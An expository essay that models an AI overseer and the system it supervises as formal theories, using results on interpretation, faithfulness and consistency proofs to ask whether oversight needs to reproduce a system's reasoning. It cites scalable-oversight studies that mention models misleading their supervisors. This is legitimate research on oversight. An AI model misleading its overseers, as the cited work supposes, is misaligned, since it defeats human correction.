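# When one reasoner can simulate another, and what oversight needs from that

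## Reasoners as formal theories, and the question about oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that may be better than its supervisor at the task. It raises the question of whether the overseer must be able to reproduce the system's reasoning in its own terms, or can judge the system soundly without doing so. Proposals for scalable oversight tend to assume an answer without stating the question. Mathematical logic offers exact versions of it. Logicians compare formal theories, and they have separate definitions for several relations that everyday language does not distinguish when it speaks of "understanding" or "following" someone's reasoning.

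### Why a capability gap raises the question

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues on how to train AI systems well with limited human attention. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) shifted the emphasis from supervisors' limited attention to their limited ability. They called for supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model knows things its supervisors do not or is trying to mislead them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, if necessary through a chain in which each approved system oversees the next. They rated ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points behind can expect to win about one game in eleven.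 They estimated that, with a 400-point gap in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in three other games.

An overseer at least as capable as the system can redo the work and compare answers. This is the first method to stop working when the system becomes more capable than the overseer. If sound judgement required redoing the work, oversight would fail in the cases where it is needed.

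Some researchers hold that an overseer must understand what it approves. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, write that approving AI-written work without comprehension "is meaningless". They focus on the leading AI laboratories, which report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They propose that the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors, without AI help, and that work on it stop if they cannot. The audit requires deep understanding of a contribution's design and behaviour, but it does not expect anyone to explain the root causes of a trained model's behaviour. According to an entry on *informed oversight* at LessWrong, a web forum with much AI safety research, access to a system's thoughts helps only an overseer that understands something of the system's mental architecture.

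*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that human reviewers judge the decisions and contracts against which a machine checks a superhuman programmer's changes. Reviewers cannot judge every change, but they can judge the decisions and contracts, which are short, stable and far fewer. Some experimental evidence also suggests that people can get good answers from a system whose knowledge they lack. Bowman and colleagues gave people an unreliable chatbot to question while they answered difficult exam questions, and questions about a long story they had too little time to read. The assisted participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unassisted. The study was small, with results from four people per task, and somebody already knew the answer to every question. It shows that an overseer can do without some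 of the system's knowledge, which is weaker than showing that it can do without the system's reasoning.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) asks whether there are kinds of reasoning that work but that humans fundamentally cannot understand. One of his test cases is a program that answers questions by short deductions from a set of axioms and was selected because its past answers were right. An idealised team of humans that can see the past data could work out that the axioms make those data likely, infer that the axioms are probably true, and then follow the deductions to every conclusion the program reaches. The case is tractable because the program is close to being a formal theory.

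### Theories, proofs and truth

A reasoner, as the term is used here, is anything that draws conclusions by fixed rules. The standard exact model of a reasoner is a theory, which is a set of axioms in a formal language together with everything provable from them. *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Cheng, 2020) defines a proof in the usual way, as a finite list of formulas in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference. Logicians write T ⊢ A for "T proves A". In the theories that matter here, a program can recognise the axioms, so it can also check whether a given list is a proof, though finding a proof can be harder.

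Two theories will serve as the main examples. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is about the natural numbers. It has a handful of axioms for zero, the successor operation "plus one", addition and multiplication, and then an induction axiom for every property φ that its language can express:

(φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(x+1))) → ∀x φ(x).

In words, if 0 has the property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then all numbers have it. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is far stronger. With the axiom of choice added, mathematicians can develop nearly all of ordinary mathematics in it.

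A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. It is sound if it proves only true statements, where for arithmetic "true" means true of the ordinary natural numbers. A sound theory is consistent, since two contradictory statements cannot both be true. But a consistent theory may not be sound, and explaining how far it can fall short requires distinguishing two kinds of statement.

"This program halts" is an existence claim, which logicians call a Σ1 sentence. It states that some number passes a mechanical test, here that the program has stopped after that many steps. "This program never outputs 0" is a universal claim, or Π1 sentence. It states that every number passes a mechanical test, here that the program has not output 0 by that step. PA proves every true existence claim, because running the test on the right number gives a calculation that can be written down as a proof in PA.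 A true universal claim may have no such finite record. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, of 1931, shows that for any consistent theory that contains PA and has axioms a program can recognise, there is a true universal claim that the theory does not prove, even though it proves each instance.

Consistency is nonetheless enough to make a theory reliable about universal claims. Suppose a theory containing PA proves that every number passes some test, but 7,014 fails it. The theory can prove the result of the calculation for 7,014, so it also proves that this number fails, and it is inconsistent. This argument doesn't work for existence claims. A consistent theory can prove that a program halts when the program actually runs forever. No calculation will expose the error, because however long the program has run, it might still halt later.

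### Proofs as numbers

For one theory to reason about another, its language has to be able to describe proofs. Gödel's device was to give every formula, and every finite list of formulas, a code number. Write ⌜A⌝ for the code of A. Because checking a proof is mechanical, there is an arithmetical formula Proof_T(p, x) that holds exactly when p codes a proof in T of the formula with code x. The provability predicate follows at once:

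Prov_T(x) is the formula ∃p Proof_T(p, x).

So "T proves A" becomes the arithmetical sentence Prov_T(⌜A⌝), which logicians shorten to □A when the theory is clear. It is an existence claim, that some number codes a T-proof of A. The consistency of T becomes the sentence Con(T), defined as ¬Prov_T(⌜0 = 1⌝). This is a universal claim, that no number codes a T-proof of 0 = 1. Con(T) is equivalent to the claim that a program that searches through all possible proofs in T, and halts if it finds a contradiction, never halts.

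In the 1950s Martin Löb isolated three properties of the provability predicate that carry most of the later theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives them for PA, and they hold equally for theories that extend it:

1. If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
2. T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. T ⊢ □A → □□A.

Under the first condition, if T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable in T. Under the second, T proves that whenever it can prove an implication and its premise, it can also prove the conclusion. Under the third, T itself proves that the first condition holds.

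Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns any theory T that contains PA and has axioms a program can recognise. If T is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency:

if T is consistent, then T ⊬ Con(T).

Detlefsen (1998) explains the reason in *Gödel's theorems*. T can formalise the argument "if T is consistent, then G", where G is a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability in T. A proof of Con(T) in T would therefore yield a proof of G, and with it a contradiction.

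Gödel's theorem also gives an example of a theory that is consistent but not sound, namely PA with the false axiom ¬Con(PA) added. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so adding the axiom produces no contradiction. But the new theory proves that a program searching for contradictions in PA will eventually halt, when in fact it never does. The theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own consistency, but a different theory may be able to prove that consistency, as ZF does for PA.

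Löb's theorem answers a question Leon Henkin posed in 1952 about sentences that assert their own provability. Since PA is sound, every sentence of the form □A → A, "if PA proves A, then A", is true. One might expect PA to prove them all. Löb showed that it proves only the trivial ones, and the result holds for every theory T of the kind just described:

if T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

The proof constructs a sentence B that T proves equivalent to □B → A. Löb's three conditions then give T ⊢ □B → □A, and combining this with the assumption T ⊢ □A → A gives T ⊢ □B → A. Since T proves that □B → A is equivalent to B, T proves B, therefore □B, and therefore A. Taking A to be 0 = 1 gives Gödel's second theorem, because □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T). Löb's theorem is the main obstacle to a reasoner trusting all of its own proofs.

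### Five relations between an overseer and a system

Let T be the overseer and U the AI system whose conclusions it must judge. Logicians developed these notions to compare foundations for mathematics, so applying them to an overseer and an AI system is an inference from their work. Applied this way, they give at least five meanings to the claim that the overseer "contains" the system's reasoning.

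| Relation | What it requires of T | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Having U's axioms | T includes every axiom of U, in the same language | PA has all the axioms of the theory that remains if one deletes induction from PA |
| Interpreting U, written T ▷ U | Some translation of U's language into T's lets T prove the translation of every theorem of U | ZF interprets PA by treating the numbers as certain finite sets |
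| Proving U consistent relative to T | There is a proof that if T is consistent, so is U | If Euclid's geometry is consistent, so is the geometry that denies his parallel postulate |
| Trusting U's theorems | For each statement A in question, T proves or assumes "if U proves A, then A is true" | ZF proves, for each sentence of arithmetic, that it is true if PA proves it |
| Checking U's proofs | T verifies that a particular text is a proof in U of a particular statement | PA can confirm that a given list of formulas is a proof in ZF without accepting ZF's axioms |

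Machine-learning researchers and logicians use the word "interpret" differently. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), interpreting an AI system means explaining what it is doing in terms humans can understand. In logic, an interpretation is a translation between languages that preserves provability, whether or not a person finds the translated theorems illuminating.

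Trusting and checking are also easy to confuse, since both can end with an overseer accepting a conclusion. Trust extends to theorems the overseer hasn't yet been shown, while a check covers a single proof and establishes only that its conclusion follows from U's axioms. It doesn't establish that the axioms are true, so an overseer that has checked a thousand proofs in ZF may still have no opinion on whether ZF's axioms are true.

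The proposals about AI oversight described earlier differ in these ways, though they do not use this vocabulary. Bodkin and colleagues want humans to restate a contribution in terms they understand well, which resembles interpretation. The scheme in *Superintelligent Software Engineering* has people approve the standards while a machine checks each change against them, which is closer to proof checking. Christiano's idealised team goes further and acquires the program's axioms through the program's record of success.

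### What the model leaves out

A theory is an idealised reasoner. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* defines one as a set of sentences closed under logical consequence, so it contains everything its axioms imply, however long the shortest proof. A real system has limited time and makes mistakes. It may accept some premises without drawing an obvious conclusion from them, or accept a conclusion because of a flawed proof. Some facts about theories therefore carry over to real systems better than others. If T has no proof of a statement, extra computing time will not produce one, but the existence of a proof is little help to an overseer that cannot find it before it has to decide.

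In classical logic, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language, whereas people and AI systems often hold conflicting beliefs without asserting everything. It may also be unclear which beliefs to attribute to them. Christiano considers a bilingual system that answers the same questions differently in Spanish and in English, and suggests ascribing two sets of beliefs to it. Some systems have nothing that looks like axioms, such as his example of a program that predicts events in a room by simulating it atom by atom. To find the program's "beliefs" about the two people in the room, an overseer would first have to work out how facts about atoms bear on facts about people.

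Oversight also takes more than reasoning well about a system. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) treats it as both a state (understanding the system) and an act (exercising control over it). The capacity for oversight includes staff and monitoring tools as well as expertise, and an organisation that has this capacity may still decline to use it because of the cost. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before the output is beyond an expert's understanding. The logic of formal theories doesn't account for a shortage of reviewers, so it doesn't address that danger. It applies to a reviewer who has time to look and needs to know what looking can establish.

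## How one theory simulates another, and when the simulation is faithful

To reproduce a system's reasoning in the overseer's own terms, an overseer must be able to restate every conclusion the system can reach and prove each restatement from the overseer's own axioms. In logic, an interpretation supplies both the restatements and the proofs. Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson introduced the standard definition in 1953. *The Interpretability Logic Of All Reasonable Arithmetical Theories* (Joosten and Visser, 2000) lists, among the uses of interpretations, proving that one theory is consistent if another is and proving that no program can decide which statements a theory proves.

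### The definition

Let T be the theory that simulates and U the theory it simulates. The definition is simplest when U's language has only relation symbols. Functions such as addition cause no difficulty, because "x + y = z" can serve as a three-place relation between x, y and z. To set up an interpretation K, one chooses:

- a formula δ(x) of T's language, called the domain formula, which picks out the objects that will stand for U's objects;
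- for each basic relation of U's language, a formula of T's language with the same number of free variables.

These choices fix the translation K(A) of every formula A. The logical connectives stay as they are, so K(¬A) is ¬K(A), K(A ∧ B) is K(A) ∧ K(B), and so on. The quantifiers now range only over the chosen domain:

K(∀x A) is ∀x (δ(x) → K(A)),

K(∃x A) is ∃x (δ(x) ∧ K(A)).

K is an interpretation of U in T if T proves K(A) for every axiom A of U.

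The usual interpretation of arithmetic in ZF identifies each number with the set of all smaller numbers. Thus 0 is the empty set, 1 is {0}, 2 is {0, 1}, and ω is the set of all the numbers. The domain formula is x ∈ ω, and the formula for "x is less than y" is x ∈ y. Take the statement that there is no largest number:

∀x ∃y (x < y).

Working from the inside out, x < y becomes x ∈ y. Then ∃y (x < y) becomes ∃y (y ∈ ω ∧ x ∈ y), and the whole statement becomes

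∀x (x ∈ ω → ∃y (y ∈ ω ∧ x ∈ y)).

ZF proves that if x is in ω, then the set whose members are x and all the members of x is also in ω, and x is one of its members.

The definition allows several of T's objects together to stand for one of U's, and it allows "equals" to be translated as a relation other than equality. For instance, a theory of whole numbers can simulate fractions by using a pair (a, b) with b ≠ 0 for the fraction a/b, and counting (a, b) and (c, d) as equal when ad = bc. Logic includes the assumptions that equal things have the same properties and that at least one thing exists, but a translation could violate either one, so Visser (2021), in *Friedman-Reflexivity*, counts both among the axioms whose translations T must prove.

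### Elliptic geometry inside Euclidean space

In the elliptic plane any two lines meet, so there are no parallels. Joosten and Visser describe how to find such a plane inside ordinary three-dimensional Euclidean space. They fix a point O and define an elliptic "point" as a Euclidean line through O and an elliptic "line" as a Euclidean plane through O. A "point" is on a "line" when the Euclidean line lies in the Euclidean plane.

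One axiom of elliptic geometry is that any two distinct lines have exactly one point in common. Its translation is that any two distinct planes through O share exactly one line through O. In Euclidean space, two distinct planes that share a point intersect in exactly one line. Both planes contain O, so this line passes through O and is therefore an elliptic "point". Similarly, the axiom that two distinct points lie on exactly one line becomes the Euclidean theorem that two distinct lines through O lie in exactly one plane.

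Some theorems of elliptic geometry are false of Euclid's plane. For example, three lines through O can each be at right angles to the other two, like the edges that meet at the corner of a box. These lines are the corners of an elliptic triangle, and the three planes that each contain two of them are its sides. The planes meet at right angles, so the triangle has three right angles, whereas the angles of a triangle in Euclid's plane add up to two right angles. The two geometries do not conflict, because a theorem about the elliptic plane translates into a theorem about lines and planes through O.

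To guide intuition, Joosten and Visser also recommend thinking of an interpretation of U in T as a uniform recipe for building a structure that satisfies U's axioms inside any structure that satisfies T's. In the example, the recipe builds an elliptic plane out of the lines and planes of any Euclidean space.

### What a simulation guarantees

If T proves the translations of U's axioms, it also proves the translations of all U's theorems, and a routine can find the proofs. The routine translates a proof in U line by line. If a line is an axiom, the routine inserts T's proof of the translated axiom. If a line follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference, its translation follows from theirs, sometimes after a few extra steps to confirm that the objects involved belong to the domain.

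Joosten and Visser call the conversion efficient. One reason is that translation makes formulas only moderately more complicated. In *The Small-Is-Very-Small Principle*, Visser (2018) measures a formula's complexity by how often its quantifiers alternate between "for all" and "there is". He shows that a translation raises this measure by at most a fixed number that depends on the translation, not the formula. If U has finitely many axioms, the lengths of the inserted proofs are also fixed in advance. PA and ZF have infinitely many axioms, and the definition doesn't limit how long T's proofs of the translated axioms may be.

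One can infer that an overseer with an interpretation of a system would not have to find the system's proofs itself. It could turn a proof in U into a proof in T without understanding why the proof works.

Consistency also transfers from T to U. If U proved both A and ¬A for some sentence A, then T would prove both K(A) and ¬K(A). The construction with lines and planes therefore shows that elliptic geometry is consistent if Euclid's is.

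An interpretation of U in T does not guarantee that U's theorems are true, even if all of T's theorems are. Joosten and Visser mention, among other standard examples, an interpretation in PA of PA + ¬Con(PA), a theory that is consistent but not sound. PA proves only truths, and it proves the translation of the false axiom ¬Con(PA), so the translation is true. But the translation is about the simulated numbers, which include one that counts, within the simulation, as the code of a proof of 0 = 1.

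A theory can simulate arithmetic in more than one way, and it may prove a sentence in one simulation and refute the same sentence in another. Joosten and Visser give an example from Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB), which adds classes to ZF and has only finitely many axioms. GB neither proves nor refutes Con(ZF) for its usual numbers, proves it for a certain smaller system of numbers, and refutes it for a third system. These results don't contradict each other, because each simulation translates Con(ZF) into a different sentence in GB's language.

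### Why existence claims carry over

PA can build a system of numbers that contains a proof of 0 = 1, even though PA is consistent and no such proof exists. Explaining how this is possible requires comparing the simulated numbers with PA's own.

Suppose that T has full induction, meaning an induction axiom for every property its language can express, as PA does. Suppose also that U includes the basic axioms of arithmetic. T can then define a pairing between its own numbers and the simulated ones. The number 0 is paired with the simulated zero, and whenever n is paired with an object y, n + 1 is paired with the simulated successor of y. T's language can express this pairing because T can express statements about finite sequences. The number n is paired with y exactly when some sequence of n + 1 objects starts with the simulated zero, ends with y, and at each step moves from an object to its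 simulated successor.

T can now prove by induction that every one of its numbers has exactly one partner. It also proves that the partner of a sum is the simulated sum of the partners, and likewise for products. Finally, it proves that any simulated number smaller than the partner of n is the partner of some number smaller than n. This last proof relies on U's axioms, which imply that every number below y + 1 is either y or below y. The simulated numbers therefore begin with an exact copy of T's own.

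The simulated numbers may continue past the copy of T's numbers. U's induction axioms need not rule out these extra numbers, even though the copy contains the simulated zero and, with each number, the next one. U has induction only for properties that its own language can express. "Has a partner among T's numbers" is expressed in T's language, and, as Joosten and Visser note, U's language may have no formula for it. In PA's simulation of PA + ¬Con(PA), the supposed proof of 0 = 1 is one of these extra numbers.

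Consider now an existence claim S. If a number n passes the test in S, the calculation that shows it uses only finitely many numbers, and all of them have partners. The copy preserves sums, products and order, so the partner of n passes the simulated test. Whatever interpretation K of U one chooses,

T ⊢ S → K(S).

The converse can fail, because the number that passes the simulated test may be one of the extra numbers. For a universal claim P, T proves the reverse implication, K(P) → P, because if no simulated number fails the test, then no number in the copy fails it. A theory with full induction must therefore prove every universal claim of any theory it simulates, which severely limits what it can simulate.

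A weaker version of the result holds for theories without full induction, such as GB. It uses cuts. A cut is a definable set of numbers that contains 0, contains every number below each of its members, and is closed under addition and multiplication (the technical definition also requires closure under one faster-growing function). Full induction implies that every cut contains all the numbers. Without it, T may be unable to prove that a given cut contains them all, and may even prove that it doesn't. Pavel Pudlák showed that for every interpretation of U in T, the simulated numbers begin with a copy of some cut of T's numbers. An existence claim is certain to carry over to the simulated numbers only if the number that makes it true is in that cut.

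### Faithful simulation

An interpretation ensures that if U proves A, then T proves K(A). It is faithful if the reverse also holds, so that for every sentence A of U's language,

U ⊢ A if and only if T ⊢ K(A).

When an interpretation is unfaithful, T proves translations of sentences that U does not prove. An overseer who used an unfaithful simulation to predict a system's conclusions could therefore predict some that the system would never reach, but would not miss any that it does reach. This application to oversight is an inference from the definition.

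PA + Con(PA) has an obvious way to simulate PA, which is to translate every sentence as itself. The simulation is unfaithful, because PA + Con(PA) proves Con(PA) and PA does not. The fault lies in the choice of translation, and a different choice can remove it. Call PA + Con(PA) by the name T. Since PA can simulate PA + ¬Con(PA), so can T. Let M be an interpretation that does this, and define a new translation K that depends on whether T is consistent:

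- if Con(T) holds, K translates every sentence as itself;
- if Con(T) fails, K translates every sentence as M does.

Joosten and Visser define a mixture of this kind for any two interpretations and any sentence used to choose between them. T proves the translated axioms of PA in both cases, so K is an interpretation of PA. But T does not prove K(Con(PA)). If Con(T) fails, K agrees with M, and Con(PA) is false under M. So if T proved K(Con(PA)), it could rule out this case and thereby prove Con(T), which is impossible by Gödel's second theorem.

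The mixture removes one unwanted theorem, but a faithful interpretation has to remove all of them at once, which is not always possible. Let T now be PA + ¬Con(PA). T proves ¬Con(PA), which is an existence claim, so by the argument from the initial copy it proves K(¬Con(PA)) for every interpretation K of PA. PA itself does not prove ¬Con(PA), so T has no faithful interpretation of PA. An overseer that reasoned in T would attribute its own false belief that PA is inconsistent to every system it simulated that reasons from PA's axioms, whatever translation it used.

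In 1984 Per Lindström showed that this is the only obstacle among extensions of PA. Let T and U be consistent theories that extend PA in the language of arithmetic and have axioms a program can recognise. Then T interprets U faithfully if and only if T interprets U and U proves every existence claim that T proves. Logicians describe the second condition by saying that T is conservative over U for existence claims. It is necessary because existence claims carry over into the simulation.

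The condition always holds when T is 1-consistent, meaning that it proves no false existence claims, because U extends PA and so proves all the true ones. PA + Con(PA) therefore has some faithful interpretation of PA. Feferman, Kreisel and Orey had connected 1-consistency with faithful interpretation in a 1962 paper. *Partially conservative extensions of arithmetic* (1979) studied the more general question of when one can add an unprovable sentence to a theory without making new sentences of a given kind provable. According to its abstract, such questions are closely tied to interpretability.

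T may have a faithful interpretation of U without being able to prove that it is faithful. If T could prove that an interpretation K of U is faithful, it could prove in particular that U proves 0 = 1 whenever T proves K(0 = 1). An inconsistent T proves every sentence, including K(0 = 1), so T would have proved that if U is consistent, T is consistent. If T also proves Con(U), as PA + Con(PA) does for PA, then T would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. So an overseer that can prove a system consistent cannot prove that any of its simulations of the system is faithful. Certifying that a translation is an interpretation is easy when the interpreted theory has finitely many axioms, because T's proofs of the translated axioms are enough.

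### Theories that always have a faithful translation

Harvey Friedman found a large class of theories for which faithfulness is always possible. As Visser (2018) states the theorem, if a consistent, finitely axiomatised, sequential theory interprets U, and a program can list U's theorems, then the theory also has a faithful interpretation of U. A theory is sequential if it can code finite sequences of any of its objects. To do this, it only needs to define a membership relation among its objects that satisfies a very weak theory of sets, in which there is an empty set and, for any x and y, a set whose members are y and the members of x.

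The theorem applies even to theories that prove false existence claims. GB is sequential and has finitely many axioms, and adding the false axiom ¬Con(GB) preserves both properties. If GB is consistent, so is the enlarged theory, which can then interpret PA faithfully by Friedman's theorem. PA + ¬Con(PA) cannot do this because its full induction makes the simulated numbers begin with a copy of all the theory's own numbers, including the supposed proof of a contradiction. The enlarged GB lacks full induction, so the simulated numbers may copy only a cut that leaves out the supposed proof.

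Visser describes two results that make this more precise. Jan Krajíček showed that for every theory of Friedman's kind, there is some cut in which the theory does not prove that there is a proof of a contradiction from its axioms. Visser had earlier shown that every such theory, even if it is wrong about its usual numbers, can interpret a weak arithmetic so that it proves only true existence claims about the simulated numbers.

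Visser calls a theory trustworthy if it can faithfully interpret every theory it can interpret at all. Friedman's theorem shows that finitely axiomatised, sequential, consistent theories are trustworthy. The name could mislead in a discussion of oversight, because a trustworthy theory may have false theorems, as GB + ¬Con(GB) does.

A theory can be trustworthy without being sequential. *Rigid Theories* (Engler and Zayton, 2026) discusses two arithmetics without induction. Robinson's arithmetic, or Q, is not sequential and has a few simple axioms for successor, addition and multiplication. PA⁻, which is sequential, also has axioms for ordinary algebra and for the ordering of the numbers. Earlier results of Visser and Friedman show that both theories are trustworthy. Since each can interpret the other, each can therefore do so faithfully.

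### When the translation can be undone

Two theories can simulate each other without agreeing on much. PA + ¬Con(PA) simulates PA by translating every sentence as itself, and PA simulates PA + ¬Con(PA) using extra numbers, although PA is sound and PA + ¬Con(PA) is not. Stricter relations also place a condition on translating a sentence into the other theory's language and back.

Even when two theories interpret each other faithfully, translating a sentence into the other theory and back can change its content. PA and ZF_fin, which is ZF with the axiom that there is an infinite set replaced by its negation, interpret each other faithfully. Yet, as Engler and Zayton report from earlier work, no pair of translations between them makes every sentence provably equivalent, in its own theory, to the one that comes back.

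Engler and Zayton use this to show that PA can simulate itself faithfully in infinitely many different ways. They count two translations as different if, for some sentence, PA does not prove that the two results are equivalent. Let r be the round trip from PA to ZF_fin and back, using faithful translations both ways. Then r is a faithful translation of PA into itself, and so is r applied any number of times. If PA had only finitely many different faithful translations into itself, two of these would have to agree, say r applied n times and r applied n + m times. Since r is faithful, the n applications they share can be cancelled. PA would then prove every sentence equivalent to its translation after m round trips, which would give the kind of pair of translations that PA and ZF_fin do not have.

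A simulation can thus reproduce exactly which sentences a theory proves without settling what those sentences are about. Engler and Zayton call a theory rigid if all its interpretations of itself are essentially the same as the identity translation, and suggest that such a theory fixes the meaning of its theorems. Fedor Pakhomov and Alexander Zapryagaev proved in 2020 that the arithmetic of addition alone is rigid. In the language of set theory, no consistent extension of ZF with the axiom of choice is rigid.

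Bi-interpretability, which goes back to Gisela Ahlbrandt and Martin Ziegler in 1986, requires the round trip to bring back the whole structure. Theories T and U are bi-interpretable if each interprets the other and can define a one-to-one correspondence between its own objects and those of its doubly simulated copy. Each must also prove that its correspondence preserves all the basic relations. Bi-interpretable theories share many features. For example, if one can be stated with finitely many axioms, so can the other.

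If two theories extend PA in the same language and are bi-interpretable, they prove the same theorems. Albert Visser proved this in 2006. Suppose T simulates U and, inside that simulation, U simulates T. T's numbers are copied to the beginning of U's simulated numbers, and those are copied to the beginning of the doubly simulated numbers. Bi-interpretability also gives T a definable correspondence between its own numbers and all the doubly simulated ones. This correspondence and the combined copying both start at the same zero and follow the same successor, so by induction they agree at every number. The combined copying therefore reaches every doubly simulated number, which means neither simulation adds extra numbers. U's simulated numbers are then an exact copy of T's, so T proves everything U proves. The same argument with T and U exchanged shows that U proves everything T proves.

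If an overseer and a system both extend PA in the language of PA, then by Visser's theorem they are bi-interpretable only if they prove the same theorems. We can infer that requiring an overseer to be able to translate a system's reasoning back and forth without loss would rule out any difference in what they can prove.

The proof uses only part of PA's induction. Solidity, the property behind the result, also holds for some theories weaker than PA. According to *Tightness and solidity in fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (2025), for any fixed limit on the complexity of formulas, one of these theories includes induction for all formulas within that limit.

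Synonymy, which Karel de Bouvère introduced in 1965, is stricter still. Two theories are synonymous if they have translations whose round trips return exactly the original objects and relations, and both theories prove this. For example, the theory of partial orders written with ≤ is synonymous with the one written with <. One can translate x < y as "x ≤ y and x ≠ y", and x ≤ y as "x < y or x = y". Starting from x ≤ y, the round trip gives "(x ≤ y and x ≠ y) or x = y", which is equivalent to x ≤ y. PA is synonymous with a suitable theory of strings of symbols and with a suitable theory of finite sets, which has to include more than the axioms of ZF_fin.

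Friedman and Visser (2025), in *When Bi-Interpretability Implies Synonymy*, show when bi-interpretability implies the stronger relation of synonymy. Two bi-interpretable sequential theories, T and U, are synonymous if, in both directions, a single object stands for each simulated object and equality translates as equality. The simulated objects in each direction are then some of the simulating theory's own objects, so T's objects include a copy of U's, and that copy includes a copy of all T's objects. The Schröder–Bernstein theorem states that if each of two collections fits one-to-one into the other, there is a one-to-one correspondence between them. They prove a version that needs only very weak assumptions about sets, and Allan van Hulst checked a proof of it by computer. Friedman and Visser use the correspondence to rearrange the simulation so that it uses all of T's objects, and then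 obtain translations whose round trips are exact.

The condition on equality is necessary. Friedman and Visser construct two finitely axiomatised sequential theories that are bi-interpretable but not synonymous. Only one of the two translations does not translate equality as equality. They remark that natural examples are surprisingly hard to find.

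## What a reasoner can and cannot simulate

Among theories that extend PA, T can simulate U exactly when, for each finite part of U, T proves that part consistent. The proof uses a method for turning a proof of consistency into a translation. U doesn't have to be true. PA can simulate PA + ¬Con(PA), whose extra axiom is false, but it cannot simulate PA + Con(PA), whose extra axiom is true.

### From a consistency proof to a simulation

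Gödel's completeness theorem states that for every consistent theory there is a structure in which its axioms are true. In 1949 Leon Henkin published a simpler proof, which builds the structure out of the theory's own symbols. Since symbols have code numbers, a theory of arithmetic can describe Henkin's construction and prove that it works. This gives the arithmetised completeness theorem:

if T ⊢ Con(U), then T ▷ U.

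T must contain some arithmetic, and a program must be able to recognise U's axioms. Joosten (2018), in *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic*, outlines the construction, which has four steps:

1. Add names. For each property φ(x) that U's language can express, add a new name c and the axiom ∃x φ(x) → φ(c). In words, if anything has the property, then c has it. Do the same for properties that mention the new names. These additions cannot create a contradiction, because the original axioms say nothing about the new names.
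2. Settle every question. List all the sentences of the enlarged language and go through them in order. Accept a sentence if it is consistent with everything accepted so far, and otherwise accept its negation. Let W be the set of all accepted sentences, including the axioms. No step introduces a contradiction, because if a sentence conflicts with the earlier ones, they already imply its negation.
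3. Use the names as objects. The domain formula δ(x) states that x is the code of a name. Translate "x is less than y" as "W contains the sentence that says this of the names x and y", and treat the other relations, including equality, in the same way.
4. Compare the translation with W. For every sentence A of U's language, T proves that K(A) holds exactly when A is in W. The proof follows the structure of A. Negation works because W contains exactly one of A and ¬A, and "there is" works because the first step supplied a name for an example. Since W contains every axiom of U, T proves the translations of the axioms.

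T needs Con(U) only to know that the process starts from a consistent set.

If U contains basic arithmetic, no program can carry out this construction, because each decision in the second step depends on whether any of infinitely many possible proofs leads to a contradiction. T can define W by a formula and prove general facts about it without being able to determine which of two sentences W contains. A program could guess the contents of W and correct each guess finitely many times, but it could not always tell when a guess was final. This suggests that an overseer with this kind of simulation could translate the system's proofs but could not use the simulation to compute an answer to every question.

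By the theorem, a theory can simulate others that seem to be about something quite different. For example, PA + Con(ZF) interprets ZF. Code numbers stand for sets, and a formula of arithmetic stands for membership. A reasoner that knows only arithmetic and accepts that ZF is consistent can therefore translate every proof in set theory.

David Hilbert and Paul Bernays proved the theorem in 1939 for theories with finitely many axioms, and Hao Wang extended it in 1951 to infinite sets of axioms that a program can recognise. Solomon Feferman recalls in *My route to arithmetization* that Alonzo Church asked him to review Wang's paper. He found the arguments sketchy and worked out a modified proof along Henkin's lines. Joosten explains that working inside cuts avoids most of the induction the construction appears to need. The construction then works even in S¹₂, a weak arithmetic that Samuel Buss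 designed to match the computations a program can do in a polynomial number of steps.

### Proving consistency one finite part at a time

Let U|k be the theory whose axioms are the axioms of U with code numbers up to k. Steven Orey found that T can simulate U even if it only proves each of these finite parts consistent:

if T ⊢ Con(U|k) for every k, then T ▷ U.

This assumption is weaker than T ⊢ Con(U), because T may prove each of Con(U|0), Con(U|1), Con(U|2) and so on without proving the general statement that U|k is consistent for all k.

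PA is in this position with respect to itself. It does not prove Con(PA), but Andrzej Mostowski showed in 1952 that it proves Con(PA|k) for each k. It can do this because it can define truth for formulas up to any fixed level of complexity. Removing detours from a proof that uses only axioms of PA|k leaves only formulas below some fixed level. PA can then show by induction that every line of such a proof is true, so the last line is not 0 = 1. This method doesn't extend to all of PA at once, because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for every sentence of arithmetic. Logicians call a theory reflexive if it proves each of its finite parts consistent. Mostowski's result also holds for every theory that extends PA in the same language.

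Orey's theorem follows from the completeness theorem by a trick of Feferman's, which uses an altered list of axioms, U\*. A sentence with code k is in U\* if it is an axiom of U and U|k is consistent. T can prove that U\* is consistent. A proof of a contradiction from U\* would use only finitely many axioms, so one of them would have the largest code, v. Since that axiom is in U\*, U|v is consistent. But all the axioms in the proof belong to U|v, so the proof cannot exist. (If the proof used no axioms, logic alone would be inconsistent, and T can rule that out by describing a structure with one object.) By the completeness theorem, T therefore interprets U\*. For each actual axiom of U, T also proves that it is in U\*, because T proves that the relevant finite part of U is consistent. So T interprets U.

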